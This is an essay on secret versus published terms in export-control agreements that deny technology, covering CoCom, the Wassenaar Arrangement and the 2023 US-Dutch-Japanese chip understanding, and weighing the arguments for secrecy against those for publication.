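# Secret and Published Terms in Agreements to Deny Technology

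## What a technology-denial agreement contains and which parts can be secret

A technology-denial agreement is an understanding among supplier governments to withhold certain goods, software or know-how from certain countries or users. It usually includes a control list of items, defined mostly by technical thresholds, that firms may not export without a government licence. Arguments arise over dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as computers, machine tools and chipmaking equipment. Governments have run such agreements since the start of the Cold War, and how much of them they make public has varied widely.

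### Why suppliers need each other

If one government acts alone to stop sales of a technology, a supplier in another country may sell it to the denied country instead, which is usually called backfilling. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a recent case. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of advanced chipmaking equipment that no foreign firm could then replace. China would probably have needed decades to build substitutes alone, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

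The American controls had made that help more likely. Dutch and Japanese firms had seen little point in spending billions to challenge the American leaders in those product lines. Once the Americans left the Chinese market, the same spending could have won a monopoly there, and later a base for competing with American firms everywhere else. The United States also needed the Netherlands and Japan because in 2019 their companies held more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the lithography machines that project a circuit pattern onto silicon. The United States had almost nothing of its own to withhold in that market.

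### Three arrangements

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the Western allies' forum for controlling sales to the Soviet Union, its allies and China from 1949 to 1994. No treaty created it. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), CoCom had 17 members near its end, kept three lists of controlled items (munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods) and made every decision by consensus.

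In late January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to withhold advanced chipmaking equipment from China, and the three published no text. Sources confirmed to CSIS that the agreement includes limits on advanced lithography machines and a promise not to supply substitutes for withheld American equipment.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, covers conventional arms and dual-use items. Its founding text, the *Initial Elements*, which the members adopted in 1996, is public, and so are its control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) names the participating states, including Russia.

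### How the agreements work, in two steps

Governments first agree on what to withhold. Each government then turns the agreement into domestic rules for its own firms, a step known as national implementation. Only these domestic rules bind companies. Strictly speaking, a Dutch exporter could break Dutch law but not CoCom's rules, and it could be punished only under national law.

The European Union uses both steps today. Its member states accept commitments in Wassenaar and similar groups, and the European Commission then amends the EU's own list, which binds exporters in every member state. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts six such updates between 2021 and 2025. The next came in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It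 carried over decisions from 2025 and then faced two months of scrutiny by the Council and the Parliament, so at least most of a year separated the agreement from the binding rule.

National implementation also limits secrecy, because governments can hide their promises to each other much more easily than their orders to exporters. CoCom never published its industrial list, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, pointed out that anyone could work it out from the published American control list. That list showed which items the United States controlled alone and which it controlled jointly with its allies. Removing the items it controlled alone left approximately CoCom's industrial list.

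A government can restrict exports without changing its published control list. It can send one firm an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports. It can also start, without announcing it, to refuse applications it used to approve.

### The parts that can be secret

A technology-denial agreement has at least seven parts, and governments can choose a different level of secrecy for each.

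The most obvious part that can be secret is the agreement's existence. CoCom was "so secret that it never existed officially", as Tech Monitor put it when the members were preparing to close it down. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that France would never agree to acknowledge it publicly. But an office of Congress described CoCom in print in 1979, so by then the members were mostly withholding official acknowledgement. The governments similarly announced nothing at first about the 2023 understanding, which Swanson (2023) reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, citing people familiar with the agreement. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, said of the talks that "we only communicate in a very limited way", according to the South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden wins deal with Netherlands and Japan on China chip curbs*.

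Membership in an agreement is harder to hide than partial cooperation with it. Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral, were alternative sources for some of the goods on CoCom's lists. Neither joined CoCom, but both cooperated with it informally and somewhat unpredictably.

The agreement also contains a list of controlled items, with technical thresholds that can be exact. Wassenaar's published entry for lithography machines covers those whose light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres and those that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Argon fluoride machines, the generation below the most advanced, use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the wavelength threshold alone does not cover them. Because the entry is published, readers in China can see this as easily as readers in the Netherlands.

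Interpretive notes tell officials how to read the entries and can matter as much as the entries themselves. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* lists "interpretive notes, administrative principles, special rules and developed practice" among CoCom's operating rules and adds that these could open an exception to the embargo. Some notes marked goods that a member could license at its own discretion. Others marked goods whose sale the members would look on favourably if it met certain conditions. Someone who had the list without the notes would have thought the embargo stricter than it was. Officials also argued over who could settle questions of interpretation. In one sub-committee record that the CIA later released, the German delegate proposed an exchange of views on interpretation, and the French delegation objected that the question was political.

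Licensing policy is how a government decides applications for a listed item. A "case by case" policy lets some sales through, while a "presumption of denial" blocks almost all of them, which CSIS calls a ban in practice. Two governments can have identical lists while one sells and the other does not. The United States published its policy in October 2022, with a presumption of denial for advanced tools going to Chinese-owned plants and case-by-case review for plants in China whose owners come from trusted countries. CSIS warned that a Dutch change from one policy to the other might never be published. Licensing policy is probably the easiest important term to keep secret, because changing it leaves the list the same.

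Exceptions and denials record decisions on individual exports. CoCom's members met weekly in Paris to consider requests to export embargoed goods, and one objection was enough to block a sale. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Congress received these totals, but the arguments over particular sales stayed confidential. Some of these discussions bypassed the meetings. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it went straight to the other governments at a high political level. Wassenaar's members also send each other confidential denial notices, which report that they have refused a particular export.

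The last part is the handling of breaches, which covers who broke the agreement, who noticed, and what the others did. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the United States dealt with violations by other CoCom governments "out of the public eye", if it dealt with them at all.

### Secret, informal, non-binding and vague

These words are often used interchangeably, but they shouldn't be. A secret term is one that governments deliberately withhold from the public, though firms, legislators or even the rival may know it. CoCom's industrial list was secret in this sense, even though outsiders could infer its contents by subtraction.

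An informal agreement can be public, because "informal" refers to its legal form. The United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, in December 2025, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026 when its trade minister signed a declaration in Washington (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The declaration is public, although it is not a treaty.

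A non-binding commitment can look formal. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a secretariat, a budget and a yearly plenary meeting, but its founding text lets each member state decide whether to sell or refuse, and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

A published term can be so vague that it reveals little about what members will block. The Wassenaar Arrangement exists to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, but the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, notes that the arrangement's members have no consensus on what makes a transfer destabilizing. A threshold in nanometres can be clear to the officials who apply it even if it is secret.

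### Compliance by governments and compliance by firms

The agreements work in two steps and can fail at either one. A government complies when it writes the rules it promised, applies them as agreed and brings doubtful cases to the group. A firm complies when it asks for a licence and accepts the answer. A firm can obey its national law while its government quietly lets through what it had promised to stop. American executives in the 1970s suspected this of their European and Japanese competitors, though their evidence was mostly anecdotal. A government can also keep its promises while a firm smuggles.

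CoCom depended on exporters to report sales to their governments and on the governments to pass the applications on. The CIA thought this self-reporting was perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness, since it let dishonest businessmen, and more rarely governments, get around the controls.

Secrecy affects governments and firms differently. Governments that negotiated the terms know them even if they are unpublished, while a firm knows only what its government has told it. Days after the 2023 understanding, ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography, told Reuters that it was aware of the talks but did not know the details or how they would affect its business, according to Clarke, in *Japan, Netherlands agree to help US limit exports to China*. There was no rule yet for ASML to break, but the company also could not plan for one.

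### What was public in each case

| Part | CoCom | 2023 understanding | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Widely known; some members would not acknowledge it | In the press at once; the Dutch government confirmed new controls in March 2023 | Public |
| Members | Known | Known | Published |
| List and thresholds | Secret, but readers could infer most of it from national lists | No joint list published; national rules came later | Published |
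| Interpretive notes | Partly visible in national rules; discussion closed | None published | Technical notes appear with the list |
| Licensing policy | Embargo with exceptions by unanimous consent; the principle was known | Not published | No common policy; each state decides |
| Exceptions and denials | Totals reached the US Congress; case discussions stayed closed | Not published | Confidential among members |
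| Handling of breaches | Private diplomacy | Nothing published | No procedure in the founding text; discussions confidential |

The arrangements in this table differ in too many other ways to show whether secrecy made them work better or worse. CoCom's members were allies facing a common adversary. Wassenaar includes Russia, which has used its veto to block updates to the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains. If Wassenaar's list has fallen behind the technology, the consensus rule and the membership are enough to explain it, even if publication had no effect.

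American leverage was also different in 1949, when the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid and Western Europe's whole trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that whatever leverage had existed was gone. Washington now uses other kinds of pressure, which cause their own resentment. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. After EU trade ministers discussed it, the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). An ally that complies under such pressure might have done so whether the terms were secret or not.

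The period also matters, since the Soviet Union traded little with the West in the 1950s, while China was one of the chip industry's largest customers in 2023. Comparisons within a single arrangement are somewhat safer because the members and their leverage change less. One such comparison uses the first weeks of 2023, when the same three governments had already agreed but firms could not yet read the rules. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Chinese chipmakers expected controls and had been buying equipment as fast as they could since before October 2022.

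## The case for keeping the terms secret

The best argument for secrecy is that some governments will help to deny a technology only if they don't have to admit it to their voters or to the rival. A public agreement loses those governments, and it may also lose most of its effect, since any supplier outside it can sell the technology instead. Most of the evidence for this argument comes from CoCom, because several of its members, and some countries that never joined, told American officials roughly that their help depended on secrecy.

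### How CoCom began

According to *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret U.S. Commerce Department staff study, the United States decided in March 1948 to seek parallel export controls from Western Europe and Canada. It first negotiated with one government at a time, through the missions that ran Marshall Plan aid. Then the Europeans began consulting each other. On 17 January 1949 France, at Britain's suggestion, held an informal meeting in Paris with Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland.

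In *London Embassy Files*, Siegbert (1949), the deputy chief of the American aid mission in London, passed on a British account of the meeting. Britain and France had left the British-American zone of Germany out of the meeting, partly because they expected the other governments to speak less freely with an American in the room. The other governments wanted to handle the controls discreetly, so that the communist countries would not take them as a declaration of economic warfare. These governments also asked Britain not to publish its own list yet.

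Some of the early secrecy had more to do with bargaining than with embarrassment. The British wanted to delay publishing their list partly because it covered only 101 of the 161 items on the main American list, and they thought publishing it would narrow what Washington could negotiate with other countries. They also worried about their position in trade talks with Eastern countries.

In October 1949 the United States and five European governments formed an informal Consultative Group. The group made itself permanent in November and agreed in January 1950 to create a Coordinating Committee, which became CoCom. The committee first met in February, and the group approved its lists and principles in May.

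The group probably never had a founding text. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the members had most likely made a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow licensing rules that the group adopted unanimously. Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, traced this informality to doubts within NATO about whether a peacetime embargo was legal, and noted that the members recorded their procedures as footnotes to the control lists. Without a treaty, no government had to ask its parliament for approval, and there was no treaty text to leak.

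### Three lists and three grades

Two of CoCom's three lists, for munitions and atomic energy, caused little argument, since few people in the West wanted to sell those things to the Soviet Union. The third, the industrial list, covered dual-use goods, and the members divided it into three grades. They would not sell goods on List I unless the group granted an exception. They could sell goods on List II up to a set quantity or value, and goods on List III freely, but for List III the exporting government had to watch how the buyer used the goods and report the sale to the group.

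List I had ten headings, from metalworking machinery to rubber. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later. In August 1954 the members cut the embargo list from about 260 items to 170, the quantity list from 90 to 20 and the surveillance list from 100 to 60.

Several governments could tolerate publication of List I, which would have revealed what the members refused to sell, but did not want List II published because it would have revealed what they were still selling. Western Europe needed to sell some of those goods to the East because it bought coal, grain and timber in return.

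### The French election of 1951

On 9 May 1951 Senator James Kem of Missouri introduced an amendment to end American economic aid to any country that sent the Soviet bloc goods useful for making war matériel. The Senate approved it the next day without objection. In *460.509/5–1051*, a circular telegram to American embassies, Secretary of State Dean Acheson (1951) blamed the vote in substantial part on secrecy, which had kept Washington from giving Congress the facts about European cooperation. He wrote that general assurances would convince nobody.

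Acheson wanted to publish CoCom's existence, its membership and a detailed description of List I, and possibly List II. Eleven hours earlier, his department had asked the allies only for permission to publish general information. It had meant to withhold the lists, and also the members' names unless someone pressed for them.

The replies came within two days, and the U.S. State Department's *460.509/5–1251* (1951) summarised them for the embassies. Belgium agreed. West Germany, Canada and Denmark would agree if the others did. Britain set the same condition and wanted List II left out, and the Netherlands also had reservations about List II. Norway had not decided. Italy feared the effect on its coming elections, but reluctantly accepted whatever publicity was absolutely essential. France strongly objected.

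The French ambassador, Bonnet, took the objection to Acheson in person on 12 May. According to the Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1951), he said disclosure might disturb the French election campaign already under way, because the government had never told the French people about the trade controls, and might add a source of conflict to the four-power discussions. He asked Washington to use the material privately, or at least to publish only a general statement that cooperation had been effective.

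Willard Thorp, who was with Acheson, replied that Congress had heard enough general statements and needed specific facts. He added that the operation was "no longer a secret in fact". Bonnet said he felt certain that people in France did not know about it. Acheson ended by saying he hoped France would drop its objections if continued aid came to depend on publication.

On 14 May the State Department gave its report to congressional committees in confidence, and it planned to publish List I only as a last resort. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Kem Amendment, a conference of the two houses kept the ban on aid but let the President make exceptions on the advice of the National Security Council. Both houses passed this version on 21 May. Truman signed the bill under protest, and in October the Battle Act replaced the amendment. The confidential report may have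 helped to win the exceptions clause, but this sequence of events doesn't show whether it did.

The episode only partly supports the argument for secrecy. France, a founding member and one of the main suppliers, objected to admitting what it was doing. Most of the other members did not object, but several would consent only if everyone else did, which gave the French objection more weight. Secrecy also left the administration in Washington unable to defend its allies in public.

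### Governments that preferred not to admit it

Almost thirty years later the Office of Technology Assessment asked European officials what would happen if CoCom became a formal organisation. German officials agreed that it would probably collapse. They cited France's refusal to acknowledge CoCom and the need for parliamentary ratification, which would force governments to discuss and justify the embargo openly and, they thought, make it less effective. Several European officials said that Italy was even more reticent than France about its membership, although CoCom's president was an Italian. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected a connection with the Italian Communist Party, which had won just under a third of the vote at the last general election. American officials also thought it unwise to formalise CoCom. When the United States proposed a treaty in the 1980s, Western European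 delegates said that their parliaments would not approve one.

I expect officials would say this whether or not it was true, because people tend to make concessions when they believe a partner is close to leaving.

The Office of Technology Assessment called its own interviews impressionistic. The officials were also predicting the combined effect of two changes, public acknowledgement and parliamentary ratification, so part of their answer supports informality rather than secrecy.

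The neutral countries are better evidence because the record covers what their governments did as well as what they feared. Switzerland warned as early as 1949 that if its talks with the Americans became public, it would have to flatly deny that it intended to cooperate. *No room for neutrality* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) uses archives from several countries to show how much cooperation followed anyway.

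Sweden gave way first, after the United States limited and delayed sales of strategic materials to Swedish buyers. In June 1951 the American ambassador reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official. Sweden promised not to re-export American strategic goods to the East and to avoid selling its own there if possible. The Swedish government told companies to refuse orders for goods on CoCom's lists unless it had approved the sale, and to hide the reason by claiming that they lacked capacity or raw materials.

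The Swiss bargained harder. In early July an American negotiator, Linder, went to Bern, where the Swiss offered to hold their strategic exports at the "normal" level of 1949–50. Patterson (1951), in *460.509/7–351*, forwarded Linder's calculation that the offer, which added existing contracts to the quotas, could let exports in 1951 reach nearly twice that level. Patterson (1951), in *460.509/7–451*, reported that the next day the Swiss called an embargo "impossible" because of their special position, and Linder said he could not recommend licences for the American goods they wanted.

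Later that month they reached the oral Hotz-Linder agreement. Switzerland would cut its exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level, stricter than the "normal" level but slightly looser than CoCom's own rules. The Swiss government ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had shortened its lists, but continued to restrict the trade.

Sweden and Switzerland cooperated because of American pressure and some dislike of the Soviet Union. Secrecy made it easier for them to give way. An unofficial agreement could satisfy both the United States and Sweden because, as the historian Birgit Karlsson observes in a passage quoted by Jensen-Eriksen, the United States cared more about the content of the policy than its form, while Sweden cared more about the form.

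It had drawbacks for the neutrals, though. They had to keep proving that they were trustworthy, and they could not join the smaller CoCom members in blocking American proposals. Poland once failed to buy ball bearings from Sweden and then got them from NATO countries.

### The condition for joining

The argument from these cases has four steps:

1. Denial works only if nearly all the important suppliers take part.
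2. Some of those suppliers would pay a penalty if their part became known, such as lost votes, retaliation by the rival or a legal challenge.
3. Secrecy makes it less likely that they will pay it.
4. Some suppliers will therefore join a secret agreement and refuse an identical public one.

In a simple model, a government joins if S > C + p × D, where S is its security gain, C is the cost of joining (mostly lost sales), p is the chance of exposure and D is the penalty for exposure. Publishing the agreement sets p to 1.

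Suppose, hypothetically, that joining an agreement gains a government 10 in security, loses it 3 in sales, and would bring a penalty of 9 if its voters found out. If the agreement is public, the government's total loss from joining is 3 + 9 = 12, which is more than 10, so it stays out. If the agreement is secret and the chance of exposure is 30 percent, the expected loss is 3 + 2.7 = 5.7, so it joins. It would still join at any chance of exposure below about 78 percent, since (10 − 3) / 9 is about 0.78. Secret terms can therefore make joining worthwhile even when they are quite likely to leak.

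With a penalty of 5, the same government would join whether the terms were secret or published, because 3 + 5 is only 8. If its security gain were 2, it would not join in either case. Secrecy changes the decision only for governments in between, so what matters in practice is whether an important supplier is among them.

One government's domestic politics can decide the outcome for every supplier. Suppose two other suppliers also lose 3 in sales but face an exposure penalty of only 1. Each gains 10 if all three join, but only 3 if one stays out and backfills. In a public agreement the embarrassed government stays out, so each of the others would lose 4 to gain 3, and they stay out too. In a secret agreement with the same 30 percent chance of exposure, all three join.

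The penalty is the hardest term to measure, and only the government concerned knows much about it. It also changes with time. Bonnet was worried about an election already under way, and a delay might have met much of that concern. The penalty could even be negative for some governments, which would want the agreement known because it helps them. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the CoCom list gave Tokyo a convenient reason to refuse if China pressed Japan to sell it ships, aircraft or machinery with clear strategic significance. In 1955 the Commerce Department counted among CoCom's accomplishments that common controls helped governments to withstand criticism at home.

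### Two defences from outside export control

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends secret agreements more generally in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (2017). Deeks estimates that the United States concludes about a dozen legally binding ones a year, and probably many more that are only politically binding. Deeks gives five reasons why states use them. Disclosure may defeat the agreement's purpose, as with a promise to share intelligence from a classified source. Secrecy may let negotiators be more open with each other, for example about the number of their nuclear weapons. A state may want to protect its partner's pride or sovereignty. It may also want to hide a commitment that its public would probably oppose, or one of doubtful legality. Deeks finds the last two motives troubling.

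Both troubling motives contributed a good deal to CoCom's secrecy. Bonnet wanted to keep the controls out of an election, and the founders doubted that the embargo was legal. The recruitment argument is strong in practice because governments fear their own voters, and that fear is one of the motives Deeks is least willing to excuse.

Deeks would probably judge CoCom more favorably on its content. Most of the secret American commitments that have come to light are consistent with the UN Charter, and many strengthen a state's ability to defend itself or its allies. CoCom's members would have described their embargo the same way. Deeks admits that this evidence is incomplete, since worse agreements may have stayed hidden, and proposes procedural protections to reduce the harm to democracy.

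The other defence comes from game theory. Bradley Smith and Peter Bils published a model of secret military alliances in 2026, which PoliSciData's *When Secrecy Beats Public Alliances* summarises. An alliance can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but in their model, announcing a new alliance also reveals its members' intentions. The enemy may learn that they are hostile and decide to attack, so the members sometimes do better to hide the pact.

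Technology denial fits this reasoning fairly well, and in one respect better than military alliances do. An embargo deprives the buyer of a machine whether or not the buyer knows why, so secrecy weakens an embargo less than it weakens an alliance. Publishing the terms carries a similar risk of provoking the target. The governments that met in Paris in January 1949 feared this, and fear of Chinese retaliation probably played a comparable part in 2023.

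But in the model, the mere option of forming secret pacts can also weaken public ones, because outsiders can no longer take public commitments at face value. Something like this may have happened to the neutrals. Soviet leaders kept doubting their neutrality, and Jensen-Eriksen concludes from the archives that the suspicion was well founded.

### Was it still a secret?

Thorp's remark to Bonnet is an objection to the case for secrecy. Polish negotiators knew about the British list by January 1949 and practically asked for a copy. If the rival already knew about it then, and the State Department thought the secret was gone by 1951, it is hard to see what the members were protecting.

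Bonnet answered that the French public did not know, and that was what mattered for his purposes. In the condition above, p is the chance that the people who can impose the penalty find out and their government then has to defend itself. Polish trade officials could not impose that penalty because they could not vote in France. A newspaper story that ministers decline to discuss is also less damaging than an official list of members, because every government on the list has to answer questions.

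This answer justifies hiding that a particular government takes part, but gives much less reason to hide technical thresholds, which few voters would ever read. It also became weaker with time. In October 1953 a British minister told Parliament that Britain played a full part in an "informal organisation" that coordinated controls on strategic exports, as Hansard's *Consultative Group Co-operation Committee* (1953) records. Under the Battle Act, the State Department published annual reports with details of the allied sales that the President had excused. France and Italy stayed in CoCom through these disclosures. Either the penalty was smaller than they had feared, or it was enough for them to keep quiet themselves while others talked.

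### Parliaments

A more serious objection is that secrecy lets governments escape their own legislatures, and the German officials of 1979 came close to offering this as an advantage. British members of parliament complained about this for years. In April 1957, according to Hansard's *Paris Consultative Group* (1957), an MP named Rankin called the group "a sort of modern Star Chamber", after the royal court that Parliament abolished in 1641. The minister, Ormsby-Gore, replied that the group had no executive functions, and that publishing its proceedings would spoil the frank discussion of strategic problems that governments held there before each took its own decision.

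This defence has some merit. Governments never published the proposals, but they did announce their decisions, as another minister had pointed out in Hansard (1954), so MPs could see what their government forbade and argue about it.

Ministers had been saying for months that they wanted changes to the controls on trade with China, but nothing changed, and MPs could not tell whether the government was pressing for change or hiding behind its allies. When an MP asked how many governments in the allied group favoured relaxing the controls, Ormsby-Gore refused to say, though he did reveal that the group's China Committee had met 47 times in the past year. Another minister would not give the dates of its meetings, because that would breach Britain's commitments to the group, according to Hansard's *East West Trade*. One MP, Younger, said it was unreasonable to ask the country "to take this matter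 on trust" any longer.

Governments can brief legislators in confidence, as Washington did in May 1951 and as Bonnet himself had been willing to accept. This informs some legislators while keeping the facts from the rival and from foreign voters. But those legislators cannot explain their votes to their constituents, and the 1951 briefing did not stop Congress from passing the amendment.

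## The case for publishing the terms

A confidential briefing informs some legislators, but exporters, courts and ordinary citizens still can't see what their government has promised. People need to be able to read a rule to obey it, challenge it, or check whether officials apply it fairly. Governments accepted a version of this argument for treaties after the First World War, but they have mostly not applied it to technology-denial agreements because those are not treaties.

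### Open covenants

In January 1918 Woodrow Wilson, the American president, put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first among his terms for ending the war. The Bolsheviks had recently published the secret treaties the Tsar's government had made with its allies, and many people blamed such pacts for the war.

The founders of the League of Nations turned Wilson's idea into a rule in Article 18 of its Covenant. Members had to register every new treaty or "international engagement" with the Secretariat, which would publish it, and no such treaty was binding until it was registered. *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson, 2017) credits Wilson personally with the clause on binding force.

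France and Belgium soon got round the rule. In September 1920 they concluded a military accord and registered only the letters in which they approved it. Eric Drummond, the League's secretary-general, decided that his officials had to assume the accord was consistent with the Covenant and rely on "the pledged word of France and Belgium". The next year a committee of lawyers proposed a milder penalty, under which a government could not invoke an unregistered treaty before the League's bodies or the international court.

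The UN's founders chose much the same penalty in 1945. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register "every treaty and every international agreement" as soon as possible, and the UN Secretariat publishes them. A party to an unregistered agreement may not invoke it before any organ of the UN, including the International Court of Justice. That penalty matters only to a government that might want to sue. CoCom's members settled their disputes in private, so they would have lost very little.

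Article 102 does not cover political understandings, which governments do not intend to be legally binding. CoCom probably rested on a gentlemen's agreement. In 2023 some officials told CSIS that "understanding" described the chipmaking talks better than "deal", though they said this was because some details were still open.

Governments used this form long before CoCom. In 1907 and 1908, the United States and Japan agreed to limit Japanese emigration. Washington first wanted a treaty that the Senate would approve, but a treaty would have exposed the Japanese government to criticism at home, so the two governments put the terms into a long series of diplomatic letters.

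Anyone who wants these agreements published therefore has to argue from the purpose of Article 102, since its wording doesn't help. The argument is fair, because an informal understanding that leads three governments to rewrite their export rules can affect firms and citizens more than most registered treaties do. But the principle would need a limit, because governments reach informal understandings all the time. Even Lord Robert Cecil, who helped draft the Covenant, agreed that the League should find a way to exempt minor engagements that would be very inconvenient to publish.

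### Fair notice

The fair-notice argument is that if a government fines a firm or jails its managers for breaking a rule it kept from them, it punishes people who had no chance to obey. The punishment also can't deter other firms, since they don't know what to avoid. And officials can pick whom to punish, because nobody outside the government can tell whether a case falls under the rule.

A trade dispute over apples shows a mild form of the problem. On 21 April 1988 the European Economic Community published import quotas for apples that counted shipments from the middle of February. Traders had been using up the quotas for two months before they could read them. According to the WTO's *Publication and Administration of Trade Regulations*, a guide to past rulings, a panel found in 1989 that the back-dating broke international trade rules on publication.

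U.S. export control law has long required the government to give notice. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* required the Commerce Department to publish a notice whenever it changed the controls on national security exports. If the department refused a licence, it had to tell the applicant what changes to the goods, if any, would make the sale acceptable, or name officials who could discuss it.

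Fair notice is a strong reason to publish the control list and any test that decides whether a firm has broken the law, but a much weaker reason to publish licensing policy or the members' discussions. A firm that is unsure about a sale can apply for a licence, and if the government refuses, the firm loses the sale but faces no penalty. Applying can be slow, though. In July 1954 British firms had 150 applications outstanding to sell machine tools to the Soviet Union, and one MP complained that applicants generally waited many months for an answer.

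### How Britain came to publish its list

In June 1951 Britain published its first embargo list, which covered goods that firms could not sell to China. It probably did so because that embargo rested on a public UN resolution. It kept the Soviet list secret. When an MP asked in 1952 for a complete list of forbidden goods, the trade minister, Peter Thorneycroft, pointed to the China list and described the Soviet controls in general terms, as Hansard (1952) records. In February 1954, according to Hansard (1954), he told another MP that the Soviet embargo covered about 250 items and the China embargo about 480, but MPs could read only the China list.

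On 1 June 1954 an MP named Bing asked when the government would publish CoCom's List II, the quantity list. Amory, a minister, replied that the participating countries would have to agree on publication. "So far it has not been the practice to publish," he added, according to Hansard.

Eight weeks later Thorneycroft announced that CoCom had agreed to shorten its lists. He gave the number of items and almost nothing else. Harold Wilson, a former trade minister and future prime minister, objected that the figures "may mean nothing or very little" and asked about machine tools. Thorneycroft would say only that the lists included some. Another MP asked whether a third fewer items meant a third less trade under control, and Thorneycroft said the two were difficult to compare, partly because CoCom had also redefined some of the remaining items. Hansard records that he hoped to publish the lists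 after consulting the other countries, and that until then exporters could ask his officials about particular products.

The list appeared in the Board of Trade Journal on 16 October 1954, a date Thorneycroft later confirmed in Hansard (1956). The CIA's *List of Export Control Lists* (1956) describes it as unclassified and as corresponding to CoCom's Lists I and II, but records CoCom's own edition of August 1954 as Secret. CoCom's members were therefore keeping a document secret when its contents were available in a British trade journal. In December 1954 Britain also published an order that corresponded to List I alone, so a careful reader could have told the two lists apart.

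Britain's conduct weakens the argument that allies will cooperate only in secret. In May 1951 it asked Washington to leave List II out of any publication, but three years later Britain itself published the equivalent of List II. By then the list was much less embarrassing, because CoCom had just removed most of its items. Britain also published the goods as its own national controls, so France did not have to admit to anything. CoCom lasted another forty years, so publishing a national list evidently did little harm, but nobody knows what would have happened if CoCom had published the same items under its own name.

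Thorneycroft was pleased with the published list and told MPs on 28 October that "everybody should know where they are". Ian Mikardo, the MP who had complained about delays, answered that many products would not precisely fit any entry in even the most carefully drawn list, and that firms would still have to apply case by case. The list also left out ships, because CoCom's members were still arguing about them. Thorneycroft wanted to wait until they had finished, but other MPs complained in the same Hansard exchange that Soviet orders were going to yards elsewhere in Europe.

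By July 1955 Thorneycroft was promising to publish changes to the list "in accordance with the usual practice", according to Hansard (1955), though 13 months earlier the practice had been not to publish.

Ministers refused to go further. In June 1956 an MP named Collins asked for a list of the embargoed goods that CoCom's members were selling as exceptions. Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, said the details were confidential. Hansard shows that Collins also wanted British manufacturers to be allowed to sell the strategic goods that France had included in its new trade agreement with the Soviet Union, so he had some reason to wonder what the other members were permitting. In March 1958 an MP asked for the list of goods that Britain was about to propose to the committee in Paris. David Eccles, the trade minister, replied that "such lists are always confidential" (Hansard, 1958).

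### Are published national rules enough?

Defenders of secrecy have a good reply to the fair-notice argument. Only national rules bind firms, so if every government publishes its own rules, firms have all the notice they need, and the governments can keep their agreement private. This is mostly right about punishment. A British exporter who read the Board of Trade Journal in October 1954 had fair notice of which goods needed a licence.

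The reply is weaker when a published rule depends on facts the government keeps secret. The British order of December 1954 included a test of whether there was "reasonable cause to believe" that certain goods would be re-exported to the Soviet bloc or China. An MP asked Thorneycroft for a note explaining what kinds of cases currently met the test, and his full answer was "No" (Hansard, 1954). He may have had a good reason, since a note about suspicious trade routes would also have helped smugglers choose others. But an honest exporter could read the whole order and still not know which customers to worry about.

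Congress evidently thought in 1979 that the published American list was not enough. In Section 5(i) of the Export Administration Act, it told the President to negotiate with the other CoCom governments for publication of the committee's list "together with all notes, understandings, and other aspects" of their agreement, and of every later change. In the same section, Congress called for a shorter list that every member could accept and enforce, more effective enforcement, and periodic meetings of senior officials. It treated publication as part of making CoCom work better.

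Other parts of the Act suggest why an American exporter might have needed CoCom's terms as well as the American rules. The Commerce Department could issue a licence for a single sale or for many. Congress told it to require single-sale licences, as far as practicable, only in certain cases, including when CoCom's rules required the members to approve the export. An exporter who could not read those rules could not easily tell whether the department had demanded the right licence.

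Foreign competition raised a similar difficulty. The department normally had to approve a sale if the buyer could get comparable goods elsewhere, including from other CoCom countries, but it could not accept an applicant's word for this without supporting evidence. An American firm might therefore need evidence of what French or Japanese firms were selling, and the most useful evidence, the exceptions CoCom had granted those firms, was confidential.

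CoCom never published its industrial list, so section 5(i) failed in its main purpose. Congress could order a president to ask the allies to publish it, but it could not make them agree, and France still would not publicly admit that the committee existed.

### The argument from trade law

Trade law may require more openness than the UN Charter does. Article X of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO now administers, requires governments to publish their laws and general rulings on imports and exports promptly, so that traders can learn the rules. It also requires them to publish "agreements affecting international trade policy" that are in force between governments or their agencies.

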